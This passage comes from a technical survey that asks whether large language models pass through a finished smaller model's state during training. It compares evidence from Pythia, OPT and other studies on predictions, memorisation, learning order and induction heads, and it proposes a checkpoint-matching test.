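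KL divergence also avoids a weakness of average loss. The large model's average loss minus the small model's is the average of ln[S(v)/L(v)] over the true tokens. This logarithm is positive where the small model did better and negative where the large one did, so large differences can cancel out. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so differences at separate positions can't cancel.

Top-choice agreement, the share of positions at which two models rank the same token first, is easier to interpret but cruder. It misses the disagreement about Sydney and Melbourne, and it can exaggerate trivial disagreements. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 and the other reverses them, their top choices differ even though their KL divergence is only about 0.0002 nats. Reporting both measures makes sense.

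Correlation, which several studies use, can also misrepresent how similar two models' predictions are. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) gives two examples. Two untrained models both spread their probability almost evenly across tokens, so their predictions are nearly identical, but their correlation is near zero because the tiny differences between tokens are random. Two models that predict only from overall word frequency, one more confidently than the other, would have a correlation near one despite giving quite different probabilities.

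### How much do two runs of the same model differ?

A KL divergence of 0.2 nats between a small and a large model counts as a match if two runs of the small model with different seeds are also 0.2 nats apart, but not if they are only 0.02 nats apart.

Fehlauer's team measured this seed baseline in PolyPythias, using five of the ten runs at each size. They compared the runs' predictions on 4,662 tokens of text from the Pile's validation set and found four phases:

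- Until about step 16, all the models give nearly even probabilities and so resemble one another.
- From step 16 to step 256, they become more alike as they all learn how common each word is.
- From step 256 to step 2,000, they rapidly become less alike as they begin to use context.
- After step 2,000, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest hardly do.

The smallest models are less alike after training than before it, even though every model's loss keeps falling throughout. Two runs can therefore both get better at predicting text while their predictions move apart.

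At the smallest sizes, then, there is no single finished model to compare against. Different training runs end with similar losses but different predictions, and a large model could hardly pass through all of them. Runs agree well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. A single average would hide this difference, so the baseline has to be calculated separately for common and rare words.

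Multiple-choice answers show some of the same pattern. The agreement of about 0.5 that van der Wal's team found between finished runs is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two models choose the same answer on 62.5% of questions and would do so on 25% by chance, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.5. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and fell to its final level by step 10,000. The models agreed most when they had only just begun to give non-random answers, so high agreement can mean that both models have learned very little. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a model's agreement with its own final answers was also only about 0.5, no higher than the agreement between two finished runs.

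Two of the ten 410M runs behind these baselines, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their loss, and van der Wal's team treat them as outliers. Fehlauer's team included seed 3, which may make 410M models look more variable than they normally are. There are no extra seeds above 410M, so nobody knows how much two 12B Pythia runs would differ. Fehlauer's results suggest that larger models vary less, but applying this to 12B means extrapolating from much smaller models.

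### Checkpoints with the wrong weights

All of this assumes that a file labelled step 16,000 contains the weights from that step, but for Pythia 2.8B it often doesn't. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* detected the three identical 2.8B checkpoints by computing a hash of each file, a short code that depends on every byte of the contents. Xun found faulty 2.8B files the same way.

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an audit from February 2026, traced the problem through five generations of uploads. It found that in the current standard version, two of the three file formats contained the same weights at every step, and the third contained copies of the model trained on the deduplicated Pile. By October, *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) reported somewhat different errors. The files for steps 54,000 to 64,000 held the final weights, and one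 outdated file was attached to 77 steps. The reports may differ because EleutherAI had begun to repair the files by then. Two researchers who load the same step could therefore get different weights, depending on the file format and the date.

Such a fault could easily produce a false result. Suppose a researcher wants to know when the 2.8B model matches the finished 410M model, and the file for step 16,000 actually contains the final weights. The large model would appear to have gone far past the small one by then, so the researcher would look for the match too early or conclude that there wasn't one.

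The deduplicated 2.8B files are intact, but EleutherAI may have trained the model on the wrong data. When the audit restarted training from the model's first checkpoint on each version of the Pile, the standard version consistently gave results closer to the released weights. A 70M model tested in the same way came out closer with the deduplicated version, as it should. The audit calls this evidence "convincing but not conclusive". *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) had already left out the 2.8B model because its checkpoints didn't seem to fit the order of its training data. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* also reports a defective checkpoint in the 1B model, at step 116,000.

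### An adequate test

The best models for testing the endpoint match are probably Pythia 160M and 410M, because each has ten runs. With the published constants, the 410M model reaches the finished 160M model's loss after about 43 billion tokens (around step 21,000). With the refitted constants, it does so after about 27 billion (around step 13,000). The released checkpoints in this range are 1,000 steps apart, and the loss changes by only about 0.01 nats from one to the next, so they should be close enough together for the test.

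The researcher would first hash every checkpoint file to check that no two steps share the same weights, then measure loss on held-out text and find the checkpoint in each 410M run that matches the loss of a finished 160M model. Some of the 410M runs would need extra training with a falling learning rate so that they are as settled as the finished 160M models. The main result would be the KL divergence between each 410M model and each finished 160M model, reported with how often their top predictions agree, separately for common and rare words.

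The models in each pair should have different seeds. The original 160M and 410M models might agree more closely than two 160M models trained with different seeds only because the original models share a data order.

The endpoint match would pass if the 410M models came about as close to the finished 160M models as those models are to one another. This test is too easy at the very smallest sizes, where models trained from different seeds differ so much that many other models might pass as well. As a control, the researcher could flatten the finished 410M model's probabilities, making it less confident until its loss rose to the 160M model's. This altered model would match the small model's loss without ever having been near its state. If the unfinished 410M model is no closer to the small one than this control is, the resemblance probably comes from equal loss alone.

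Comparing the 410M checkpoints with earlier checkpoints of the 160M model would also test the prediction, drawn from von Baer's account, that the 410M checkpoints resemble those earlier checkpoints more than the finished 160M model. The researcher should set the rules for choosing checkpoints and judging a match before seeing any results, because two runs with 154 checkpoints each give over 23,000 possible pairs, and some will look similar by chance.

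## Do large models make a finished small model's predictions on the way?

In 2022, Xia and colleagues ran a version of the matched-loss comparison on Meta's OPT models. They tracked predictions across training checkpoints for six model sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and concluded that models with the same perplexity make similar predictions regardless of size. If that were true of every prediction, it would amount to the endpoint match. But most of their evidence concerns averages, and the exceptions they report occur where we would expect a finished small model to be most distinctive.

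### Tokens that rise, fall or stay put

Xia and colleagues took the first 2,048 tokens of each of 50 texts from PG-19, a collection of old books. They had every checkpoint predict each token after the first from the ones before it, which gave 102,350 predictions per checkpoint. They found similar patterns on Wikipedia and film subtitles.

For each prediction, they listed the perplexities that a model's successive checkpoints gave to the true token, and fitted a straight line to the list. The line starts at some checkpoint j, usually 10% of the way through training, and measures later perplexities relative to the one there:

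PPL(i) / PPL(j) = α + β(i − j)

A token is rising if its slope β is positive and statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning the model is getting worse at predicting it. A token is falling if β is negative and significant. A token is stagnating if it has no significant slope and its first and last perplexities are both within 5% of the average for the series. For example, a token with perplexities of 10.0, 10.2, 9.9 and 10.1 is stagnating, while one with perplexities of 10, 20, 8 and 17 swings too much to belong to any group.

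Stagnating tokens are mostly prepositions, articles, punctuation marks and the later pieces of split words. Tokens that stagnate in the 1.3B model after the first tenth of training also stagnate in the larger models. But tokens that have stagnated in the 175B model are often still improving in the smaller ones. The large model has therefore finished learning roughly all the tokens that the small model has, plus others.

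Tokens whose perplexity rises are better evidence. When a token's perplexity rises in the 1.3B model, it tends to rise and then fall in the larger models. The larger models seem to learn the small model's mistake and later correct it. This shared temporary setback is harder to explain by improvement alone than shared gains are, since any two improving models will have some gains in common. Xia and colleagues checked these tokens' parts of speech and positions in the text but could not work out what they have in common.

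They then plotted each group's perplexity against validation perplexity, the model's perplexity on a broad mix of held-out text. The curves for different model sizes nearly overlap, except on the tokens chosen because their perplexity rises in the 1.3B model. On those tokens, the 1.3B model's curve keeps rising, while the larger models' curves rise and then fall together.

This exception matters for the endpoint match because it concerns the later part of a small model's training. But some of it may come from how the team chose the tokens. They picked the ones on which the 1.3B model got worse, and some of that worsening must be chance variation in a single run. The larger models would not share that chance variation even if they otherwise followed the same path. A second 1.3B run would show how much of the gap is due to chance, but the study has only one run of each size.

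### Texts that small models prefer

If an unfinished 30B model were nearly the same as the finished 125M model, the two would also agree on text that the small model finds unusually likely. Such text is hard to write by hand. Xia and colleagues tried film subtitles with 20% to 100% of the tokens replaced by random ones, and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but the larger models gave both a lower perplexity than the smaller models did.

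They therefore generated the text from the models themselves. At each position, they subtracted the finished 30B model's probability for every token from the finished 125M model's, removed the tokens with negative results, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. Suppose the 125M model gives four words probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the 30B model gives them 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The differences are −0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, so only the second and third words remain, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The small model's most probable word is removed because the large model gives it an even higher probability.

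The team generated 50-token continuations from the first five tokens of real documents, and longer ones as a check. The continuations are mostly grammatical but strange. In one, the narrator wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep.

The method nearly guarantees that the finished 125M model assigns these texts a higher probability than the finished 30B model does. It doesn't guarantee anything about the other sizes, but perplexity on the texts increases with size across the whole OPT family and also in GPT-Neo, an EleutherAI family trained on the Pile. The texts therefore seem to reflect something about small models in general, as well as the quirks of one 125M run.

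During training, the 125M model's perplexity on these texts falls and then levels off. The 1.3B model's perplexity falls and then rises, and the larger models' perplexity rises. Xia and colleagues conclude that every model goes through a stage of assigning such texts higher probability, and that small models stay at that stage while larger ones move past it. This would fit truncated development, in which the small model is like a large one that stopped early.

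The evidence that every model goes through this stage comes mainly from the 1.3B model. The study's earliest 13B and 30B checkpoints are from step 2,000, when those models had already trained on 8 billion tokens (four million per step). They may have gone through the stage before then, or not at all.

The same gap makes it hard to compare the 30B model with the finished 125M model. With either the published or the refitted constants, the Chinchilla formula predicts that a 30B model reaches the finished 125M model's loss after less than 4 billion tokens. A real run would probably take longer because its learning rate is still high at that point, but the best match could easily fall before the first 30B checkpoint. For the finished 1.3B model, the formula predicts a match between 20 and 35 billion tokens, a range the checkpoints cover well.

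Xia and colleagues also plotted perplexity on the generated texts against validation perplexity. The curves for different model sizes largely agree on text generated from either model alone or from the sum of their probabilities, but they diverge on text generated by subtracting either model's probabilities from the other's. Models of different sizes with the same validation perplexity therefore assign different perplexities to the subtraction texts, and the team concludes that the models' predictions are similar but not identical.

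That conclusion seems right, and it counts against any version of the endpoint match that requires the two models to make the same predictions on every input. It's weaker evidence against a looser version, because the method searches for the words on which two finished models' predictions differ most. The predictions of two 125M models with different seeds would probably also differ on text made by subtracting one model's predictions from the other's.

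### How much can the overlapping curves show?

The curves are averages over large groups of tokens, so they can overlap even if the models do well on different tokens within a group. Some overlap is also inevitable when models have equal perplexity on the whole text, since a model that does worse on one group must do better on the rest.

The sorting rules cover only about 60% of the tokens. On the remaining tokens, after the first tenth of training, perplexity rises slightly and then falls in the three smallest models, while in the three largest it falls or levels off. But each model has its own set of remaining tokens, so the difference may come from the tokens rather than the models.

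The significance test is also weak for over 100,000 series. Many tokens will pass a threshold of p < 0.05 by chance, particularly because successive checkpoints of the same run are not independent. But chance can't explain all the trends, because tokens chosen for their trend in one model often follow a related trend in others.

Without a seed baseline, we also can't say whether the remaining gaps between sizes are larger than the gaps between two runs of the same size. The last 1.3B checkpoint in the series is from step 260,000 of 300,000, so the small model in the study had not quite finished training.

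The OPT results therefore suggest that models of different sizes get better and worse at fairly similar things as their perplexity falls. But they don't show that an unfinished large model makes the same individual predictions as a finished small one.

### Test scores at equal loss

Xia and colleagues also tested the checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public benchmark collection, with two solved examples before each question. Average accuracy closely followed validation perplexity, and the curves for different sizes again overlapped. The curves separated when the team plotted accuracy against compute or training tokens. Smaller models did better at equal compute, except for the 125M model, while larger models did better at equal numbers of training tokens. Results on single tasks varied much more from one checkpoint to the next but still broadly followed perplexity.

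In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the same idea on models they trained themselves. Their three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens on 12 datasets, including trivia, reading comprehension and mathematics. On each dataset, the scores of all three sizes fell on roughly the same curve when plotted against training loss. The rank correlation between loss and score, where −1 means a lower loss always goes with a higher score, ranged from −0.996 on trivia questions to −0.804 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

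A second experiment avoids the problem of unfinished learning-rate schedules. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens each, with schedules that ended when training did. Finished models with equal loss again had similar scores, whatever their size, so the link between loss and scores isn't limited to half-trained models. The intermediate checkpoints of these runs followed the same trend with more scatter.

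The Pythia models gave the same result on six tasks, including LAMBADA. The exception was Meta's LLaMA-65B, which did worse in the first tenth of its training than smaller LLaMA models with the same loss. Du and colleagues had no LLaMA checkpoints, so they read the values off published charts, and they suggest that smoothing in those charts may have distorted the early points. If the gap is real, the unfinished LLaMA-65B differed from smaller models even in its scores.

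High correlations don't rule out a small effect of model size. Scores on most of these tasks improve a lot over training, so the correlation would stay close to −1 even if the large model were consistently a point or two ahead at the same loss.

Some of the agreement also means very little, because models that are guessing will have similar scores whatever else they have learned. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, all three sizes stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues see this as a real threshold, while Xia and colleagues found smooth improvement during training on tasks that seemed to show sudden jumps between finished models. But both teams found that size makes little difference to the scores of models with the same loss.

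We can't tell from either result which questions the models get right. The endpoint match predicts equal scores at equal loss, but so do many other accounts.

### Image classifiers, one picture at a time

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared networks' predictions on each input separately, although their networks classified images rather than processing language. Most of the work used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained 2,296 configurations, which differed in architecture, size, training method and random seed, and recorded each at about 70 points in training. This gave them 151,407 models to compare.

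They measured the difference between two models with the Bhattacharyya distance. If the models give category c probabilities of p(c) and q(c), the distance for one picture is

−ln Σ √(p(c) × q(c))

where the sum is over all the categories. Suppose one network gives a picture a probability of 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog, and the other gives 0.5 for each. The distance is −ln(√0.4 + √0.1), or about 0.053. As with KL divergence, differences on separate pictures can't cancel out.

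To pair up moments in different runs, the team defined progress as how far a model's predictions have moved from equal probabilities for every category towards complete confidence in the correct labels. They compared runs at equal progress, which is similar to matching by loss.

The runs were so alike that three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in the distances between models, although the full set of predictions has 450,000 dimensions. Architecture made the most difference to a network's path. A residual network with 0.3 million parameters and one with 43.9 million followed similar paths, but the larger one got further in the same number of training steps. Mao and colleagues suggest that the two make the same kinds of predictions and that the larger one simply learns faster.

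Unlike the OPT study, this one has a seed baseline. Networks that differed only in their initial weights were typically about 0.05 from their average at the same level of progress. Nearly all the different configurations were further apart than that, so small and large networks probably follow similar but not identical paths. The comparison is rough because two runs are usually further from each other than from their average.

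But the CIFAR-10 networks differ more in how fast they move along the path than in how far they get. The median training error was 0.6% for the small residual network and 0.0% for the large one, so both get almost to the end, and the main comparison of paths used only networks that had reached zero training error. It is less surprising that two paths are similar in the middle when they start and finish in nearly the same place. A small language model, by contrast, finishes well short of where a larger one does because its capacity is limited.

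Two other results are closer to the case of language models. On pictures not used in training, the small residual network finished with a median error of 17.6% and the large one with 9.6%, but their paths were again similar. On ImageNet, a harder dataset with 1,000 categories, even the training errors differed. ResNet-18, with 11.6 million parameters, had a median training error of 22.7%, while ResNet-50, with 25.6 million, had 15.8%. Mao and colleagues describe these two networks' paths as "quite similar" and found that the larger network progressed faster.

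These results give some support to the idea that a small network's path is the early part of a large one's. But the ImageNet comparison is limited, because it has only five runs of each residual network, the networks differ in size by only about a factor of two, and it covers only the general shape of the paths. A direct test would take a finished ResNet-18, find the ResNet-50 checkpoint with equal progress, and compare the distance between those two models with the distance between two finished ResNet-18s.

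### Which passages do Pythia models memorise?

Memorisation allows language models to be compared passage by passage, because a model either reproduces a given passage or doesn't. In the Pythia memorisation study, Biderman and colleagues compared the finished 12B model with smaller finished models and with partly trained 12B models. Recall is the share of the finished 12B model's memorised passages that the other model has also memorised. Precision is the share of the other model's memorised passages that the finished 12B model has also memorised. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of the number of passages the other model has memorised to the number the finished 12B model has memorised.

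The table shows the study's figures, the results of that calculation, and each model's approximate share of the 12B run's compute. The checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences of the training data.

| Model | Share of the full 12B run's compute | Precision | Recall | Passages memorised for every 100 that the finished 12B model memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21 |
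| Finished 1B | 8% | 93.1% | 51.2% | 55 |
| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% | 54 |
| Finished 2.8B | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% | 72 |
| 12B after 44 million sequences | 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% | 63 |
| Finished 6.9B | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90 |
| 12B after 85 million sequences | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% | 78 |

The high precision means the finished 12B model has memorised nearly everything the finished small models have. This fits the idea that large models learn what small ones learn and then learn more. It would also happen if some passages were easy to memorise, for example because they appear many times in the data.

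Finished smaller models predict better for the compute they use than early checkpoints of the 12B model. The 1B model took about half as much compute as the first 12B checkpoint and has slightly higher recall. The 6.9B model took about as much as the third 12B checkpoint and has clearly higher recall. When Biderman and colleagues compared models at equal compute, larger models predicted better at the smallest compute budgets. Size made no difference at around 1% of the full run's compute, and from around 10% the smallest model trained with a given budget was best. They also corrected an earlier draft, in which an error in their code had led them to report much higher recall for the checkpoints.

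The finished 1B model and the first 12B checkpoint have almost the same recall in the table, but they may have memorised different passages. For every 100 passages that the finished 12B model memorised, the two could have from 1 to 50 in common, and we would expect about 26 by chance. The study never compares a finished small model directly with an unfinished large one, so its results don't narrow this range.

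The two models also could not match across the whole dataset, because the checkpoint has trained on only 16% of the text and the finished 1B model has trained on all of it. In the paper that introduced the suite, Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's place in the training order has no effect on whether a Pythia model memorises it. Much of what the finished 1B model has memorised is therefore probably text that the 12B checkpoint has not yet trained on, except where a passage also appeared earlier in the training order. A fair comparison would use only text that both models have trained on.

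The strict definition of memorisation can also hide similarities, because a model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right counts as not having memorised the passage. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of Pythia's memorisation, counted token by token, happens before step 20,000, and exact reproduction of all 32 tokens comes later. The first 12B checkpoint in the table is from about step 22,500, so it may be closer to memorising many of the remaining passages than its recall suggests. Comparing the number of correct tokens in each passage would be more informative.

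The endpoint match is best tested on passages that a finished small model has memorised and the finished 12B model has not. For the 1B model, these are 6.9% of the total. If the 12B model passed through the finished 1B model's state, then at some checkpoint it should have memorised most of the ones it had already trained on, and it should have lost them later. The finished 12B model does fail to reproduce 8.2% of the passages that its first tested checkpoint had memorised. The next step would be to check whether these are the same passages.

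## Do models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order?

Two models can learn the same skills in the same order without ever being in the same state, because the order leaves out how good a model is at one skill when it starts learning the next. But a shared order can guarantee a shared state if we define the state only by which tests a model passes. Suppose passing means scoring above 80%, and a finished small model passes copying and plurals but fails translation. If all models passed the same tests in exactly the same order and never went back to failing one, a large model would also at some point pass copying and plurals but fail translation.

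If models of every size learned skills in exactly the same order, a larger model would at some point in training pass the same tests as a finished smaller one. This match would be very coarse, because two models can pass the same tests while getting different questions right. But real models follow a shared order only roughly, and they sometimes lose skills.

### From single words to longer sequences

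The broadest evidence for a shared order concerns n-grams, which are sequences of n words. A simple way to predict the next word is to count n-grams in a large body of text. After "drank a cup of", a 1-gram prediction uses only how common each word is, a 2-gram prediction uses what usually follows "of", and a 5-gram prediction uses all four words. If "drank a cup of" occurs 100 times in the text and is followed by "tea" 60 times, the 5-gram prediction gives "tea" a probability of 0.6. When the text doesn't contain the long sequence, the method uses a shorter one and applies a penalty.

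In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, James Michaelov, Roger Levy and Benjamin Bergen compared these predictions with those of 1,418 checkpoints. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and most were transformers, the design that Pythia, OPT and GPT-2 share. The team also trained small models with two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier word. They tested each checkpoint on about 78,000 words in sentences that none of the models had trained on.

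Every model's predictions first resemble those of a 1-gram model, then a 2-gram model, and so on up to a 5-gram model. As they become more similar to the predictions of each longer n-gram model, they become less similar to those of the shorter ones.

Large models move further away from short n-grams during training than small models do. By the end, small models correlate with 5-grams about as strongly as large ones, or nearly so. A finished small model's predictions therefore correlate strongly with both long and short n-grams. A large model might pass through the same combination, or it might move away from short n-grams before its predictions resemble 5-grams as closely. Michaelov's team plotted each model against its own training steps and didn't pair models by loss, so their results leave this open.

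The study explains much of the variance in the models' predictions with three simple measures, which are a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to the words before it. The fit peaks early in training, at between 86% and 98% depending on the model, when predictions depend most on word frequency. It then falls, most of all in the largest models, although the measures still explain at least half the variance after the first steps of training. The models are therefore easiest to describe in the same simple terms when they have learned very little, and by the end the measures leave enough variance unexplained that two models could differ considerably.

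The 18 models that the team trained themselves were even more alike. From step 80 onwards, their predictions at each step correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between transformers, Mamba and RWKV. This is good evidence that a model's design matters less than we might expect. All 18 models had between 130 and 169 million parameters, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of size.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may largely determine the order of the phases, whatever the model. The timing is less regular, since larger Pythia models generally go through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the smaller of the two GPT-2 models went through them earlier than the larger.

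### Grammar

The findings on grammar are less clear-cut. *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024) reports that Choshen and colleagues (2022) followed two kinds of language model and found that they acquired grammatical phenomena in a stable order. Some scores got worse during training, but they did so consistently across both kinds of model and different initial weights.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß tested six Pythia models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a lower perplexity, so guessing scores 50%.

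Averaged within each area of grammar, the 1.4B model's scores rose in the first 4–5% of training and then stayed fairly level. The curves for individual sets were much less orderly. Of the 402 curves for the Pythia models, 22% were irregular, meaning the score fell and didn't recover, or kept jumping up and down. Irregular curves were less common in the larger models, but a set that was difficult for a small model was often difficult for the larger ones too.

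The usual shape of a curve also changes with model size. Almost half of the 14M model's curves are flat at first, then rise suddenly and level off. Models of 160M and up have no curves like this, and more than half of their curves rise quickly from the start. The small and large models may still learn in the same way at different speeds, because the study used only ten checkpoints from the first tenth of training and could have missed a short flat stretch in a model that learns fast.

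Bunzeck and Zarrieß also compared how scores changed from each checkpoint to the next. Curves for the same area of grammar resembled one another more than curves from the same model did, at least for areas such as subject-verb agreement. This fits the idea that the material shapes learning more than model size does. But the curves grouped only loosely, the researchers sorted them into shapes partly by eye, and they did not rank the areas of grammar by when each model learned them, so the results are only indirect evidence about order.

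Some early successes may reflect word frequencies rather than grammar. In one of the sets, the correct sentence always has a word such as "her" where the wrong one has a word such as "herself". "Her" is about 27 times as common as "herself" in a large collection of web text, so a model that has learned only word frequencies would usually choose correctly. Models of all sizes learn word frequencies very early, so on this set they would all seem to grasp pronouns early.

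### Ranking 91 tasks

A more direct test is to record when each model learns each skill and compare the order across models. Emmy Liu and colleagues did this with 91 tasks in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string of letters or naming a country's capital, and 38 combine simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model and counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

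They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models tended to learn copying first, then changing letter case, then plurals and other word forms, then translation. They learned many of the combined tasks last or not at all.

The paper gives this average for 45 pairs of models, but it describes only nine models, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, which make 36 pairs. The other nine pairs come from a tenth model in the table of results, Pythia 2.8B. Several of that model's published files contain the wrong weights, but the result doesn't depend on it, because the 36 pairs without it have an average of 0.82.

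Within Pythia, the 2.8B model's correlations are 0.72 with the 410M model, 0.77 with the 1.4B model and 0.91 with the 12B model. The next table gives the values for the other three pairs and shows how they change under the team's other definitions of learning a task.

| A task counts as learned when accuracy | 410M and 1.4B | 1.4B and 12B | 410M and 12B | Average of all 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
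| first passes 80% | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| first passes 50% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| stays above 80% for three checkpoints | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| reaches half of the model's own best | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| reaches 80% of the model's own best | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Across all the families, the strong agreement holds for fixed pass marks but not for marks set relative to each model's own best score. Liu and colleagues argue that a relative mark can be meaningless for a weak model. If a model never gets more than 10% of translations right, it reaches half of its best at 5%, which may be a few lucky answers. This seems right but doesn't fully explain the difference, because within Pythia the agreement is almost as strong at half of the model's own best as at a fixed 80%. The shared order therefore depends less on the type of pass mark within Pythia than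 it does across families.

Ties may also raise the agreement measured with fixed pass marks. The team put all the tasks that a model never learns in joint last place, so two models that fail the same tasks will have similar rankings even if they learned the rest in different orders. For example, if two models learn the same five of ten tasks in opposite orders and never learn the other five, their rank correlation is still 0.72. A relative mark removes most of these ties, since any model with a score above zero reaches half of its own best at some point. Some of the fall from 0.86 to 0.53 may therefore come from losing the ties.

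The ties are still useful, though. If a large model passes through a small model's finished state, it should learn all the tasks the small model learns before any the small model never learns. An easy check would be to list the tasks that the finished 410M model passes, find the 12B checkpoint that passes the same number, and count how many tasks both pass.

A model's ability seems to affect the order more than its family does. The correlation is 0.92 between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 1B, which differ in design and training text, but only 0.72 between OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 13B, which belong to the same family. The lowest correlation, 0.64, is between Pythia 410M and OLMo 2 13B. This pattern may come partly from ties, because models of similar ability probably fail many of the same tasks, but the order could also change somewhat as models get larger.

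Part of the order may be hard to avoid at any model size, because some tasks combine simpler ones. For example, we would expect a model to learn to write "running" before it can reliably write "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts, but in 19 they learned it before one of the parts, and in three before both.

The study has only one run per size, so it can't show whether models of different sizes differ more than models of the same size trained with different seeds. Its checkpoints are also roughly 20 billion tokens apart, so they can't show the order in which models learn skills within the first few billion tokens.

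### Do the changes happen at the same time?

Models of different sizes can learn the same things in the same order but at different points in training. The induction head is the best-known case in which both the order and the timing seem to match. It is an attention component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a story mentions "Orla Venn" once and "Orla" comes up again, an induction head makes "Venn" more likely.

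Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads appear suddenly and early in training in models of any size with at least two layers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, report that the heads in that earlier work appeared at 1 to 3 billion tokens.

In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) found the same pattern in the 70M, 160M and 410M Pythia models. He showed them random sequences of tokens, each repeated once, and measured how much better they predicted the second copy than the first. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the improvement was only 0.02 nats. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, it was 9.7 nats, which is close to perfect copying. The 70M model later lost some of this ability.

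The Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show that the timing was the same. They jump from step 512 to step 1,000, so one model could have been almost twice as fast as another without it showing. Howe also trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed, and the slowest took 31% longer than the fastest. Pythia's checkpoints could not reveal a difference of that size between a small and a large model.

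Aoyama and colleagues had more control over timing because they trained many of their own models. They found that the number of training steps before induction heads appear depends on the number of sequences in each batch, B, and the number of tokens in each sequence, C:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Adding model size did not significantly improve the prediction for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Doubling the batch size makes the heads appear after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that the heads appear after 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts about 800 million, somewhat earlier than Howe's measurements suggest. Two billion tokens is therefore not a general threshold, and the Pythia models may have similar timing because they share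 the same batch and sequence sizes.

The formula seems to fail for the first OLMo models. Their batches contain about four million tokens, so the formula predicts that induction heads will form after a little over 1 billion tokens. Howe found that copying was still below his threshold at 8 billion tokens and passed it by 12 billion. An OLMo 2 model passed it somewhere between 1 billion and 21 billion tokens, a range too wide to be informative.

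One possible reason is the learning rate, which the formula leaves out. When Howe halved the learning rate of his small models, the delay between an early sign of induction and induction itself more than doubled. Learning rate also complicates the comparison within Pythia, because the 70M model's peak rate is over three times the 410M model's. A larger model might learn induction faster if both models had the same learning rate, but in Pythia its lower rate could cancel out that advantage.

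Even if the timing is the same, it only covers a period within the first 1% of a Pythia run. The result therefore supports a common start but can't show whether the large model later passes through the small one's finished state.

### Predicting how long people take to read

Researchers can use human reading times to follow models much further into training. People tend to spend longer on words that are hard to predict, so researchers can test how well the probability a model gives each word predicts the time readers spend on it. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) did this for all eight sizes of Pythia, using data from 181 people reading ten stories and ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials.

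Most of the models predicted reading times best at step 1,000, after about two billion tokens, when size made no consistent difference. Their predictions then got worse by different amounts, and by the end of training, the larger each of the eight models was, the worse it predicted reading times. Oh and Schuler's explanation is that large models with a lot of training become better than people at predicting words, particularly nouns and adjectives, so they assign high probabilities to words that slow readers down.

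They also trained eight smaller models, the largest the size of Pythia 70M. Some of the smallest reached their best at about step 2,000 and then stayed there. This resembles truncated development, since these models seem to lack the capacity to reach the stage where larger ones become less like human readers.

The peak at two billion tokens also depended on how the models were trained. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, trained GPT-2 models with different batch sizes. The models peaked after very different numbers of tokens, but each peaked at about the time its specialised attention heads, including induction heads, appeared. This held for three of the four sets of reading data.

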